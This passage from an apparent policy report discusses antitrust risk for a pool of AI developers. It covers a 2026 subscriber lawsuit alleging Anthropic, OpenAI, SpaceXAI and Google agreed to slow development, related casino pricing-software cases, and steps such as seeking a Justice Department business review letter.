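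Government guidance wouldn't stop private suits either. On 18 September, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In July, a federal appeals court had revived a suit against Atlantic City casinos that allegedly gave current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures to the same pricing software. Another appeals court had rejected a similar Las Vegas case the year before, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A pool should therefore keep prices, customer lists and launch dates out of the files that raters see.

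The pool could also send the Justice Department its formula and procedures and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The pool should do this before collecting any premiums. A favorable letter might persuade a judge, but B could still sue.
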